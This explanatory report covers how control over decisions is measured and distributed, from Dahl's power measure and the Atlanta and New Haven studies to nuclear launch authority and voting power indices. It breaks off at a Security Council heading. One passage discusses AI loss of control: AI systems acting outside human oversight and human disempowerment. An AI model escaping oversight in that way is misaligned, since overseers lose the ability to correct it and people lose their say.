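# How control over major decisions is distributed among states, leaders and institutions

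## What it means to control a decision

Political science, law, economics and organisation theory all study who can settle matters that affect very large numbers of people, such as whether a state uses nuclear weapons, which bills become law, what a large company does with its money, and when a developer releases a powerful AI system. Constitutions and company charters give someone formal authority, which is the right to make a decision, whether or not that person exercises it in practice. But advisers, lenders, lobbyists and subordinates also affect what happens, sometimes more than the person with formal authority does. Social scientists have disagreed since the 1950s about how to tell who controls a decision, and much of the disagreement was about two American cities, Atlanta and New Haven.

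Controlling a decision can mean signing it, being able to block it, framing the options or shaping what the signatories want. Who controlled the rebuilding of Church Street, the main downtown street of New Haven, Connecticut, depends on which of these is meant. In the mid-1950s the city planned a new hotel, department stores, offices and a large parking garage there, and the federal government provided a grant of $13.3 million and a loan of $25.8 million. The sociologist G. William Domhoff, in *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?*, traced the decision through letters and interview transcripts. Mayor Richard Lee accepted the plan on the city's behalf. The Housing and Home Finance Agency in Washington could have stopped it by withholding the money, which made the agency a veto player, an actor whose agreement a policy needs before it can go ahead. Edward Logue, Lee's development administrator,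 drew the project's boundaries on a city map, but officers of the First New Haven National Bank had told him that they would back only a large scheme. Prescott Bush, a US senator and a trustee of Yale University, pressed the agency to approve a plan that stretched its rules. Yale and the downtown businesses had favoured redevelopment before Lee took office in 1954, so they probably had some influence on what the mayor's team wanted. Small shopkeepers on the street learned from the newspapers that they would have to leave.

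### Influence as a difference in probabilities

The Yale political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), tried to put the everyday idea of power into a form that researchers could measure. On that idea, one person has power over another if the first can get the second to act differently from how the second would have acted anyway. Dahl turned this into a subtraction. Let p1 be the probability that a respondent does something when an actor takes a given step, and p2 the probability that the respondent does it when the actor does not take that step. The amount of power is then

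M = p1 − p2.

In Dahl's example, a US president wants a tax increase. If the Senate passes one with probability 0.4 after the president appeals to the nation on television, and with probability 0.1 without the appeal, M is the difference, 0.3. If a professor asks a student to read a book over the holidays, and the chance that the student reads it is 1 in 100 with or without the request, M is zero. A threat to fail the student might raise the chance to 99 in 100, and M to 0.98. M is negative when a request makes the requested action less likely, as when a father asks his son to mow the lawn and the son reliably goes swimming instead.

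Dahl used "power", "influence" and "control" interchangeably, but they are worth separating. Influence is any effect an actor has on a decision, even one too weak to settle it, and M measures influence. The president in the example influences the Senate, but the tax increase still fails six times in ten, and few people would call that control.

Dahl added that the actor's step must come before the response and be connected to it. Both conditions matter in practice. For example, a corporation's top officials might comply at once with every policy the president announces, when the head of the sales department had put each of those policies to the president first. Anyone who looked only at the organisation chart and the record of obedience would wrongly conclude that the president controlled the decisions.

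Each value of M, Dahl's measure of power, applies to one actor, one kind of action, one set of respondents and one kind of response, and Dahl saw no valid way to add these values together. He could get ten students to turn up for an examination on a Friday afternoon. The New Haven police could keep about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the parking limit. No one can say whether Dahl or the police had more power without first deciding that the two cases are comparable.

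The shares of several actors in one decision do not add up to one either. Suppose a mayor and a bank both support a project that needs the agreement of both. If either withdrew, the probability of the project would fall from 1 to 0, so each has an M of 1. If the support of either were enough, the probability would stay at 1 when one withdrew, so each would have an M of 0, even though together they brought the project about. An actor's influence depends on what the others do, which is why voting power indices are calculated over all possible coalitions or voting orders.

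The data needed to measure control are seldom available for real institutions. Dahl and two colleagues used roll calls from 1946 to 1954 to rank 34 US senators by how much the Senate's chance of passing a measure varied with each senator's position. Nobody had kept a systematic record of what senators did before a vote, so they had to use the votes instead. Dahl pointed out that a "chameleon" who guesses what the majority will do and votes the same way would rank at the top, even though the Senate has power over that senator and not the other way round. Any study that compares what people wanted with what governments did has the same problem.

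### Agendas and preferences

Researchers also have to choose which responses to examine, and those of the period mostly chose visible decisions. In *Two Faces of Power*, Bachrach and Baratz (1962) objected that an actor can also exercise power by sustaining values and procedures that keep an issue out of public life. When this succeeds completely, there is no decision to study. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), they called the practice of limiting actual decisions to "safe" issues nondecision-making. It is one form of agenda control, which means choosing which options decision-makers get to consider. A more ordinary form is drawing up the shortlist, as Logue did with his map.

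A study of a small American town, given the pseudonym Springdale, provides an example. The school administrators there had grievances, but nobody ever voted them down. They kept quiet because they knew that rural values prevailed in the town, that it settled its affairs by unanimous vote and that most of its leaders were not professionals.

One objection to the concept of nondecisions is that no one can observe an event that did not happen. Bachrach and Baratz replied that researchers can observe the grievance and the rules and values that stand in its way. That seems right for Springdale, where researchers had talked to the administrators. A later critique, *Nondecisions and Power* (1975), is harder to answer. It argues that the concept lumps together covert control by particular people and a general bias in a community's values. This is a serious confusion for the study of control. If a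 mayor's allies bury a complaint, they have exercised agenda control. But a tradition of unanimity can also stop the complaint by discouraging it, and if nobody upholds the tradition for that purpose, no one controlled the result.

Visible decisions can mislead about who holds power. A president who sends Congress only bills it will like may see all of them pass, but this does not show that he has power over Congress. Mayor Lee of New Haven had an advisory commission of prominent citizens that never vetoed his proposals, and Dahl took this as evidence that the commission was virtually powerless. *Two Faces of Power* argues that it is no less plausible that the commission, or the interests it represented, had so much power that Lee never proposed anything it would oppose. The record of proposals and approvals would look the same in either case, so deciding between the two readings would require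 knowing what Lee considered and dropped.

The political theorist Steven Lukes went further in *Power: A Radical View* (1974), arguing that an actor may shape what other people want, so that they have no grievance to suppress. Dahl had granted in 1958 that an elite might create a "false consensus" of this sort, but held that only a study of concrete key decisions could confirm it. Measuring this influence requires knowing p2 in Dahl's notation, here the chance that people would have wanted the same thing without it. That chance is usually unknown, and without some evidence about it, both contentment and discontent can be mistaken for proof of manipulation. Bachrach and Baratz suggested a further difficulty, that a dominant group may be unaware of its dominance because nobody has ever seriously challenged it.

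### Control as setting and achieving goals

A group that unknowingly dominates has influence, but Dahl's measure, M, cannot settle whether it also has control, because M does not depend on what the actor intended. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) includes intention in its definition of control, which is the ability to set goals that are attainable but not bound to happen anyway, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, humanity does not control the sunrise, which needs no action from anyone, and a lottery winner did not control the draw, because luck is not reliable. A person, a firm, a state or a loose community such as a field of research can set the goals.

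On one account, an actor must meet four conditions to control a decision. First, it must be able to set goals and replace them when they fail, as a delivery company does when snow closes a road and it has to reroute parcels. Second, it needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, in which each round of sensing picks up the effects of the last action. Third, it needs enough capacity to meet whatever disturbs its plans, which the cybernetician Ross Ashby called requisite variety. A heating system that copes with mild weather but fails in a blizzard does not control the room's temperature. Capacity counts only if the actor will use it, so a heater set never to run at full power is weaker than its specification. The same is largely true of a legal power that its holder would never dare to use. Fourth, the goals of subordinate parts must fit those of the whole. The delivery company relies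 on drivers who have their own reasons to arrive on time, and it shapes those reasons with rules and bonuses.

Giving drivers more discretion lets them deal with more surprises, but it also lets them depart further from what the company wants. Any government that delegates to an army or a civil service faces the same trade-off between capacity and alignment.

Under this definition, the backers of the Church Street project had control in one respect, since they could carry it out despite disturbances. Bush dealt with the federal agency, and when the developer pulled out, the city turned to Yale for a $4.5 million loan and the project went ahead. But the project was meant to draw suburban shoppers back downtown, and by Domhoff's account it failed to do so. The planners had pressed on even though state highway officials told them, during a dispute over a connecting road, that New Haven was already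 moving towards its north-eastern suburbs. The backers therefore prevailed on the decision without controlling the outcome they wanted from it. Chin and colleagues allow for this, since an actor can be in control of one goal and not of another that it serves.

A weakness of the definition is that Chin and colleagues let an observer infer unstated goals from behaviour. If the observer infers a government's goals from what it brought about, the government will seem to have achieved them all. The definition is useful only where there is separate evidence of what the actor was trying to do, such as minutes, orders or public commitments.

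Writing about AI often conflates two senses of "loss of control". In the first, people can no longer direct or constrain an AI system, and it acts outside human oversight. In the second, people can no longer direct outcomes they care about, such as a reliable food supply. Chin and colleagues argue that either can happen without the other. Fake evidence made with AI can overwhelm a court until it no longer reaches sound verdicts, even though every AI system involved did what its user asked and none gained control of anything. Conversely, people might be unable to direct an AI system in detail and still get what they want, as a shepherd moves a flock without controlling each sheep. A large loss of the second kind is disempowerment, a steep fall in people's ability to shape what happens to them, whatever the cause.

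Some writers argue that humanity never had control and so cannot lose it. This is partly a dispute about whether control comes in degrees, but it is also a factual claim about the baseline, the distribution of control used to judge later changes. Testing that claim requires methods for finding out who controls what.

### Atlanta and New Haven

To find out who held power in Atlanta, the sociologist Floyd Hunter asked people in the city for *Community Power Structure* (1953). He compiled lists of 175 leading people, as Domhoff recounts in *Atlanta*, and had 14 well-informed professionals pick out the most important. He took the 40 names with the most votes and interviewed 27 of them about one another. They largely agreed on who mattered: owners, executives and corporate lawyers from the city's main businesses, who lived in the same neighbourhood and sat on each other's boards. Hunter concluded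 that new policies usually began in talk over lunch or at a club, passed through other business circles and private discussion groups, and became public only once the participants had settled the main points.

Hunter also asked what the city's two biggest issues were. Of 26 top leaders who answered, 23 named the downtown business association's plan for growth. Black leaders named schools and housing. One would expect this contrast if the businessmen controlled the agenda, but a difference in priorities does not by itself show that anyone kept schools and housing off it.

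Dahl objected that Hunter's informants had chosen leaders for an unspecified "project". If they had been asked separately about taxes, schools and new industry, they might have named different leaders for each. This was a fair criticism of Hunter's question, but it perhaps weakens his findings less. Hunter himself had described several pyramids of power in Atlanta, with bankers leading on one issue and the utility companies on another. The political scientist M. Kent Jennings studied the city again for a book published in 1964. He found that 23 of Hunter's top 27 again had a reputation for influence, and that most people with such a reputation had been influential on at least one of the issues he traced.

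*Who Governs?* (1961), Dahl's study of New Haven, reconstructs decisions on party nominations, public education and urban renewal, and credits influence to those who successfully initiated or vetoed proposals. Different people prevailed on different issues. Business leaders were one group among many, and Mayor Lee was the driving force behind urban renewal. Money, social standing, knowledge and public office were unequally distributed, but no one group held all of them. Dahl and others who saw power as dispersed in this way became known as pluralists.

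Domhoff re-examined the case using archives that Dahl had not used and transcripts of Dahl's interviews, which Dahl had shared. The part on schools shows most clearly what Dahl's method could miss. Dahl had traced eight decisions, on matters such as eye tests and teacher promotions, and found no business leader involved in any of them. But the school budget was drawn up by a Board of Finance, which the mayor appointed overwhelmingly from business. The elected aldermen could cut the board's estimates but not raise them. Tracing the eight decisions therefore revealed little about who set the limit on spending. Bachrach and Baratz had noticed the same gap in 1962.

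Dahl credited the urban renewal programme to the skill of Lee and his staff. By 1972, it had brought in $1,018 in federal grants per resident, compared with $453 in Newark, the next highest. Domhoff credits Yale's money and expertise and, above all, Senator Bush, who sat on the Senate committee that handled redevelopment. He concludes that the bank and Yale ruled while Lee and Logue governed.

According to Domhoff, who opposed them, the pluralists continued to insist that power can be established only by tracing decisions, and dismissed Atlanta as an atypical southern city. In his 1979 review of the re-study, Dahl objected that Domhoff had left out Jewish and Italian businesspeople by using three social clubs to identify the upper class. Domhoff replied that the clubs themselves had excluded these businesspeople.

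Domhoff's evidence shows that the bank had a large influence on the scale of the Church Street project, but not that it could have done without Lee. An earlier, wholly private scheme had collapsed when some owners held out for high prices, and Domhoff says that business leaders could not bring the dissidents into line and that Lee's staff did the essential coordinating. If each side needed the other, both had an M close to 1, and to say that the bank "ruled" goes beyond the evidence. Dahl's picture of the business community as a bystander fits the evidence even less well.

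Each method measures a different aspect of control. Domhoff's *Power Structure Research and the Hope for Democracy* describes three ways to identify powerful people, by their positions of authority, their reputations and their success on contested issues, and cites a study of Dallas in which all three led to the same people. Legal rules show formal authority, and crisis histories show whether people obeyed it. Voting power indices show who could tip an outcome under given rules, regardless of anyone's preferences. When a leader dies suddenly, for reasons unconnected with policy, the aftermath comes close to supplying Dahl's missing p2, the probability of the same outcome without the leader's action. Statistics on whose wishes policy follows can cover many decisions, but they struggle to distinguish influence from agreement with a decision that would have been made anyway, and they leave out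 proposals that never came up. Ownership data show who could replace a company's board, and indicators of national power count resources that a state may be unable to use. Evidence of agenda control and the shaping of preferences mostly emerges later, in archives and interviews, and finding changes that nobody set as a goal requires a still longer history.

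## Legal rules and crisis histories: who can order the use of nuclear weapons

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and in each one a single person or a small group has the formal authority to order their use. Few other decisions made by so small a number of people could cause as many deaths. Some governments have also published a lot about how the order would work, so nuclear weapons are a good test of how much legal rules reveal about control.

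*The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019), a survey of all nine nuclear-armed states, distinguishes the authority to order a launch from the ability to carry it out. A president has the authority but relies on missile crews to fire the weapons, and the crews have no right to decide on a launch themselves. Launch procedures connect authority to ability, and they should ensure that weapons always fire when the right person orders it and never fire otherwise. Measures that serve one of these aims tend to weaken the other, a problem the political scientist Peter Feaver calls the "always/never" dilemma.

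### From a president's choice to a launch

If Russia launched missiles at the United States, American satellites would detect the heat of their engines almost at once. The missiles would take about 30 minutes to arrive, or perhaps half that if they came from submarines near the coast. Officers at Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the headquarters in Omaha that runs the US nuclear forces, would assess the data with other warning centres and bring increasingly senior officials into a conference call until they reached the president. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates that the president would then have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide.

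The US president does not have to consult anyone before ordering a nuclear strike. The secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the commander of STRATCOM would normally give advice, but the president can ignore it, and any of them might be out of reach. According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a military aide who is always near the president carries a briefcase, the "football", containing a book of prepared strikes. The president can choose one of these or ask STRATCOM for a new plan, though planners could improvise only a small strike in the time available.

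To give the order, the president contacts the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon and reads out a code from a card known as the "biscuit". The code proves that the caller is the president but does not unlock any weapon. Officers at the centre then turn the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which could take as little as a minute. The message contains the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the missiles. Launch crews check it against a sealed card from a safe. Land-based missiles could leave about two minutes after the crews receive the order, and submarine missiles after about 15, and nobody can recall them once they are launched.

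Officials disagree about the secretary of defense's role in an order to use nuclear weapons. A former senior Pentagon official testified in 2017 that the chain of command runs from the president through the secretary to STRATCOM. William Perry, a former secretary, has said that the order can bypass the secretary, who could not stop it in any case. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" but not the chain of command. Lewis and Tertrais conclude that neither the secretary nor the chairman has a veto, so under the rules the president is the only veto player.

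American military law requires officers to obey lawful orders and disobey unlawful ones. A nuclear order is unlawful if it breaches the law of armed conflict, for example by harming civilians out of proportion to its military purpose. The senior officers at the command centre and the commander of STRATCOM are best placed to refuse, because they would know whether the warning systems showed an attack. If a president called when no crisis was under way, they would also have time to decide. Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, told Knight-Boyle that the officer who took such a call should ask for more information and bring in other officials rather than say "no". The Congressional Research Service similarly expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal.

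Refusal further down the chain would matter less. A crew in an underground bunker would not know why the order had come. Each squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five crews of two officers. A crew "votes" for a launch by turning its keys, and two votes are enough, so the six officers in the other three crews could refuse without preventing the launch. Submarine captains may have more room to object. *Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) mentions reports that captains are expected to contact their superiors if an order arrives unexpectedly.

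Legal objections would also be weaker in wartime. Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official, told Knight-Boyle that, for example, a strike that killed 7 million Russian civilians but saved 170 million Americans would be proportionate, if someone could show that it would have that effect. Lawyers would advise the officers who judged this, but no court would rule on it beforehand.

No president has ever given an order under this procedure, so nobody knows how often officers would obey, or the value of Dahl's p1, the probability of a launch given the president's order. Two episodes are often cited as evidence. In 1974 the defense secretary, James Schlesinger, worried by President Nixon's behaviour, reportedly told commanders to check any nuclear order with him or with Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state. Milley gave officers a similar instruction towards the end of Donald Trump's first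 term. Both men evidently meant to intervene, but neither had the legal power to block an order, and no order came. More recent stories are even weaker evidence. In April 2026 a claim spread that a general had stopped Trump from using the nuclear codes, but IBTimes UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?* described it as unverified.

### How sole authority arose

President Harry Truman adopted sole authority to make nuclear use less likely, though its defenders now mostly cite speed. He had played a small part in the first atomic bombings. The secretary of war and George Marshall, the army chief of staff, approved the July 1945 directive, which named Hiroshima and three other cities as targets and made the date depend on the weather. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, later described Truman's role as "noninterference". Truman could have stopped the attacks, but others had chosen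 the targets and set the timetable.

On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves reported in a memo that a third bomb would be ready within about a week. Marshall wrote on the memo that using it would require the president's express authority. Truman told his cabinet the same day that he had stopped the atomic bombing because the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible.

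A 1946 law moved American nuclear weapons from the army to a civilian commission. The weapons had no locks, so anyone who held one could set it off. When the defense secretary asked for military custody in July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Truman refused, saying he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to use one. That September the National Security Council adopted NSC-30, which left the decision to the president "when he considers such decision to be required". It was the first text to codify the president's sole authority, and a Pentagon report repeated the rule in 2024. The rule rests on policy and on the president's constitutional role as commander in chief.

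For much of the Cold War, practice departed from the rule. President Dwight Eisenhower authorised some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons, at first for air defence and from 1959 in response to any major attack if they could not reach him in time. John F. Kennedy kept these instructions, although his adviser McGeorge Bundy warned him that a subordinate commander who faced a large Russian military action could start a nuclear war "on his own initiative". Until 1968 standing orders also called for an automatic full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. Lyndon Johnson reduced these powers, and the last known advance authority ended in 1992. Because the instructions were secret, anyone who relied on NSC-30 would have thought that only the president could authorise nuclear use. Other states' published rules may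 be just as incomplete.

### The nine nuclear-armed states

The table draws mainly on Lewis and Tertrais, with later changes where they are known.

| State | Published rule | What may happen in practice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | President alone | Advisers speak but have no veto | Strong: official documents and testimony |
| Russia | President | Defence minister and chief of the general staff may have to take part | Official rule; procedure partly inferred from Soviet practice |
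| United Kingdom | Prime minister alone | Ministers may discuss it first | Good, with a dispute over the military's role |
| France | President | A general confirms the order with a code | Good, but partly from personal testimony |
| China | Central Military Commission | Xi Jinping probably decides | Weak: mostly inferred |
| Israel | None for nuclear weapons | Prime minister and probably the defence minister | Weak: mostly inferred |
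| India | Political Council, with the final decision for the prime minister | The national security adviser may have to pass on the order | Fair |
| Pakistan | National Command Authority, by consensus or majority | The army probably dominates | Public law; practice inferred |
| North Korea | Kim Jong Un | Generals may advise | Public law; practice almost unknown |

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017) argues that most nuclear-armed states limit, at least in theory, what one leader can order alone. It includes people who could obstruct an order in practice. If only the legal right to decide counts, more states leave the decision to one person, probably including Britain, France and India as well as the United States, Russia and North Korea.

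Much of the difference comes from officials who confirm that an order is genuine. In France, according to former insiders, the head of the president's military staff enters his own code. In India, the order may have to pass through the national security adviser. These officials have no right to judge the decision, but they could block it in practice if the system will not work without them.

It is still disputed whether Britain's chief of the defence staff can block a prime minister's order to use nuclear weapons. Lord Guthrie, who once held the post, told the BBC in 2008 that a chief who thought the prime minister had gone mad would make sure that nobody obeyed the order. One historian has written that the chief must add his own codes to the prime minister's, but former officials told Lewis and Tertrais that this is wrong. Guthrie was predicting what a chief would do, and he may have been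 right even if the procedure gives the chief no power to block the order.

Russia's 2014 military doctrine gives the decision to the president. But Russia is thought to have three briefcases for transmitting a launch order, one each for the president, the defence minister and probably the chief of the general staff, and outsiders do not know whether a launch requires all three. In the Soviet system, the three men were supposed to form the first command jointly. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, says a first strike would still have to go through extra people. It is reasonable to think that some of this joint control survives, but much of the detailed evidence dates from the 1990s and early 2000s.

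China's official papers say only that the Central Military Commission directly commands the country's nuclear forces. Lewis and Tertrais infer that Xi would decide alone, because he is the commission's only civilian member. Other scholars have placed the authority with the Standing Committee of the Politburo, the party's top body. A 2004 Chinese military text refers to a "highest command authority", which could mean the commission or its chair. Purges since 2023 have removed most of the commission's generals, which makes a collective decision there less plausible, although no published rule has changed.

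Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so there is no public official rule on who can order their use. Lewis and Tertrais date the practice of involving a second authority to 1967, but cannot tell whether that person authorises the order or only authenticates it. The journalist Seymour Hersh reported in 1991 that the prime minister, the defence minister and the army chief all had to agree, and that the head of the air force later had to agree too. Avner Cohen, a historian of the programme, wrote in 2010 that one "must presume" that no individual can act alone, which is an informed guess. The prime minister has sometimes also been defence minister, which would leave fewer people involved.

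North Korea's 2013 law required a final order from the supreme commander to use nuclear weapons. A September 2022 law gives Kim Jong Un sole command of them and provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system. This provision may be meant to deter attempts to kill him. It is not known whether officers have the instructions or equipment to carry out such a strike.

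Pakistan's rules are more detailed. Its National Command Authority has included five civilian and four military members, and officials have said that it would seek consensus but could decide by majority. By Lewis and Tertrais's count, the military has at most five of the ten seats on the committee responsible for nuclear use, although they suggest it has a majority. The army's political power is a better argument for military dominance. A constitutional amendment in November 2025 added to that power by creating a commander for strategic forces, whom the prime minister appoints from the army on the army chief's recommendation.

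### Three explanations of the Cuban missile crisis

A crisis can show how leaders and officers use the powers that the rules give them. On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. Kennedy learned of them two days later and gathered a group of advisers, the ExComm, who debated an air strike, an invasion and a naval blockade. He announced a blockade on 22 October. Six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles in return for a public pledge not to invade Cuba and a secret assurance that American missiles would leave Turkey.

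Kennedy himself had been unsure of his powers. Earlier that year, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, he asked the Joint Chiefs whether he could launch an immediate nuclear strike without first consulting them or the defense secretary, and they said he could.

The political scientist Graham Allison explained the Cuban missile crisis in three ways in *Essence of Decision* (1971). His first model treats each state as a single actor that picks the best means to its goals. On this view, the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba because it had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States, and Kennedy chose a blockade because it showed resolve while leaving Khrushchev a way to back down. But a wish to protect Cuba or gain leverage over Berlin would explain Khrushchev's decision almost as well. Several goals can fit the same action, which is also a weakness of Chin and colleagues'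 definition of control when observers infer goals from behaviour.

The second model concerns organisations and their routines. Soviet crews laid out the missile sites in the pattern they used at home and did little to camouflage them, which helped American analysts recognise the sites. This is what one would expect of units following their manuals, but it makes little sense as the choice of a single actor who wanted secrecy. The US Air Force could not promise that a strike would destroy every missile, which weakened the case for a strike. Kennedy had the right to choose, but military planners had shaped his options, which is a form of agenda control even if none of them meant to steer him.

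In the third model, policy results from bargaining among officials with different interests and amounts of influence. President Kennedy at first leaned towards an air strike, and the Joint Chiefs pressed for one. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, helped build support for the blockade. In Allison's account, the blockade looks less like the president's calculation alone.

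The political scientist Stephen Krasner objected in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972) that a president chooses the advisers, decides who takes part and can overrule them. The end of the crisis supports him, since Kennedy settled the Turkish missile deal with a handful of advisers and kept it from the rest of the ExComm. Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond, in *Rethinking Allison's Models* (1992), criticised Allison's models as too loosely specified to yield clear predictions. That is a serious problem for testing them against each other, but they are still useful for suggesting where to look for control. The first points to the leader's aims, the second to the supply of options and the third to the people in the room.

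Leaders did not fully control events during the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 without Moscow's permission, killing the pilot. Kennedy's advisers had earlier favoured bombing the responsible site if this happened, but he did not order the strike. The Americans who wanted to invade did not know that Soviet troops on the island also had short-range nuclear weapons.

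### The submarine B-59

On the same day, American ships hunting a Soviet submarine, B-59, dropped small explosive charges to make it surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. It was hot and short of air, its batteries were low and it had lost contact with Moscow. In the popular account, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, wanted to fire the torpedo, the political officer agreed, and Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer of the submarine brigade, prevented a nuclear war by refusing to consent.

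Much of this comes from Vadim Orlov, who led a signals intelligence team aboard. He recalled decades later that Savitsky lost his temper and ordered the crew to ready the torpedo, and that Arkhipov and the political officer then calmed him down. Orlov described no formal vote, and in his account the political officer sided with Arkhipov. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the group, doubted that Savitsky had seriously intended to fire.

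Arkhipov later said the greatest danger came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it and fired nearby. He thought a captain could easily have taken this for an attack and dived to fight. The accounts may describe different moments of the same night, and no contemporary record has settled the matter.

The officers' authority is also in doubt. Svetlana Savranskaya, a historian who compared the Soviet testimony in a 2005 article, found that the formal instructions required an order from Moscow, but that some commanders remembered oral guidance before they sailed that allowed more discretion. The torpedo had no lock that only Moscow could open, so the men on B-59 were physically able to fire it without Khrushchev's order. Discipline, and perhaps Arkhipov's judgement, kept them from doing so. Even if Orlov is right in every detail, one case cannot show how often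 other officers would have held back. Statistical work on how much individual leaders matter needs many comparable cases, and there have been too few nuclear crises to provide them.

### One decider or several

The strongest practical argument for sole authority is that the president may have only ten minutes to decide. If a second official had to agree, that person might be dead, out of reach or unwilling, and an enemy who knew this might hope to escape retaliation. The democratic argument is that giving the secretary of defense, an appointee, a veto would weaken civilian control by the president, whom voters elected. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, adds that the single chain of command helps stop commanders from acting on their own, as Truman intended.

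The argument that the president must be able to act quickly applies to fewer cases than it seems to. Nobody needs to decide within ten minutes whether to use nuclear weapons first. Even after a large Russian attack, American submarines at sea could retaliate hours or days later, and a small attack could not disarm the United States. The Union of Concerned Scientists therefore wants the use of nuclear weapons to require the agreement of several people, including some whom the president cannot dismiss. Lewis and Tertrais found no evidence that adversaries regard states that decide collectively as less credible, though there is presumably little evidence on how adversaries judge such procedures.

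Most current American proposals concern first use. A bill introduced in several versions since 2017 would forbid spending money on a first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. Sirota's *How To Stop Trump From Blowing Up The World* quotes the bill, which counts a strike as first use unless the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have confirmed to the president that a nuclear strike on the United States or its allies has taken place. Read literally, this could cover a launch in response to missiles still in flight, and it would make retaliation without Congress's approval depend on two appointed officials.

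Another bill, from 2025, would require the secretary of defense to certify to Congress that an order for a first strike was valid and lawful. A third would require the secretary to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order if war had not been declared. Knight-Boyle objects that lawyers could argue during a crisis over what counts as first use, and that a secretary whom the president appointed may be a poor check. She concludes that sole authority may be the best arrangement available while nuclear weapons exist, and that only abolishing them would remove the risk. Her objections apply much less to a duty to consult.

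Steven Andreasen and Anthony Lake, two former national security officials, proposed such a duty in the Los Angeles Times in *No single person should have the power to launch nuclear weapons* (June 2026). They want the president to consult senior cabinet members and congressional leaders when time allows, and Congress to require at least consultation before first use, with exceptions for declared wars and imminent nuclear attacks. Lewis and Tertrais also favour consultation without a veto. Such consultation would leave the president's formal authority intact and give other people a chance to change the decision, which this report calls influence.

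Other proposals would give the president more time. Perry and the policy analyst Tom Collina would take land-based missiles off alert and end the option of launching them on warning. Weaver replies that the missiles' guidance systems do not always restart properly, and that in a crisis the United States and Russia might race to put their missiles back on alert. The second point is serious because the side that finished first might be tempted to strike.

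None of this had changed the American rule by late 2026. Dumbacher thinks limits on first strikes are more likely than changes to retaliation, but few members of Congress have backed such limits. *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (Klippenstein, 2026) reports that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in September that the Pentagon was increasing the president's nuclear options. The American, Russian and Chinese leaders agreed in November to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) mentions no new limit on who may give the order, and says it is unclear whether Washington and Beijing have acted on their 2024 statement that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

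If the bill on first use became law, it might mainly affect the officers at the command centre. Before challenging an order for a first strike, they could check whether Congress had authorised it instead of having to weigh necessity and proportionality in a hurry. A president could still insist that the law was unconstitutional, and the officers would then have to decide whom to obey.

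## Mathematical measures of who can pass or block a decision

Nuclear crises are too rare to show how often officers would refuse an order. Councils and parliaments are easier to study in one respect, because their rules determine which combinations of members can pass a proposal. A mathematician can check every combination without waiting for a vote and calculate a voting power index, which measures how often a member's choice would change the outcome.

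The usual model is the simple voting game, in which each of n members votes yes or no. A group is a decisive coalition, or a winning coalition in most of the literature, if a proposal passes whenever everyone in the group votes yes, whatever the others do. Adding a member to a decisive coalition leaves it decisive. The group of all members is decisive, and the empty group is not. In a weighted game, each member has a number of votes, and a coalition is decisive if its combined votes reach a quota.

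### Votes and voting power

Suppose A, B and C have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs 51. A can pass it with either B or C, but B and C cannot pass it together because they have only 50 votes between them. B's 49 votes therefore give B no more power than C's single vote gives C, since each can help pass the proposal only by joining A.

The Banzhaf index expresses this in numbers. A member is critical in a decisive coalition if the coalition would no longer be decisive without that member. A is critical in all three decisive coalitions (AB, AC and ABC), B only in AB, and C only in AC. If η(i) is the number of coalitions in which member i is critical, then

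absolute Banzhaf index of i = η(i) / 2ⁿ⁻¹,

where 2ⁿ⁻¹ is the number of ways in which the other members can vote. A scores 3/4, and B and C score 1/4 each. Researchers more often divide η(i) by the total for all members, so that the shares add up to one. A then has 3/5 of the power, and B and C have 1/5 each.

The absolute index equals M, Dahl's measure of influence, if every other member votes by tossing a fair coin. When A and C toss coins, the proposal passes with probability 1/2 if B votes yes and 1/4 if B votes no. The difference, 1/4, is B's score.

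Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a different count in 1954. Members join the yes side one at a time, and the pivotal member is the one whose arrival makes the coalition decisive. The Shapley-Shubik index is the share of all possible orderings in which a member is pivotal. A is pivotal in four of the six orderings of A, B and C. B is pivotal only when A comes first and B second, and C only when A comes first and C second. The scores are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The general formula is a sum over every coalition in which i is critical:

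φ(i) = Σ (s − 1)! (n − s)! / n!,

where s is the number of members in the coalition.

A member of a real institution can have votes but no voting power. Petróczy (2026), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, cites Luxembourg, which from 1958 to 1972 had one of the 17 votes in the Council of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union. A decision needed 12 votes. The other five countries had four or two votes each, so their yes votes always added up to an even number. Luxembourg's vote could have changed the result only if the others had cast exactly 11 yes votes. According to *Voting in the European Union*, 14 of the 64 possible coalitions had enough votes to pass a decision, and none of them needed Luxembourg's vote.

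### The UN Security Council

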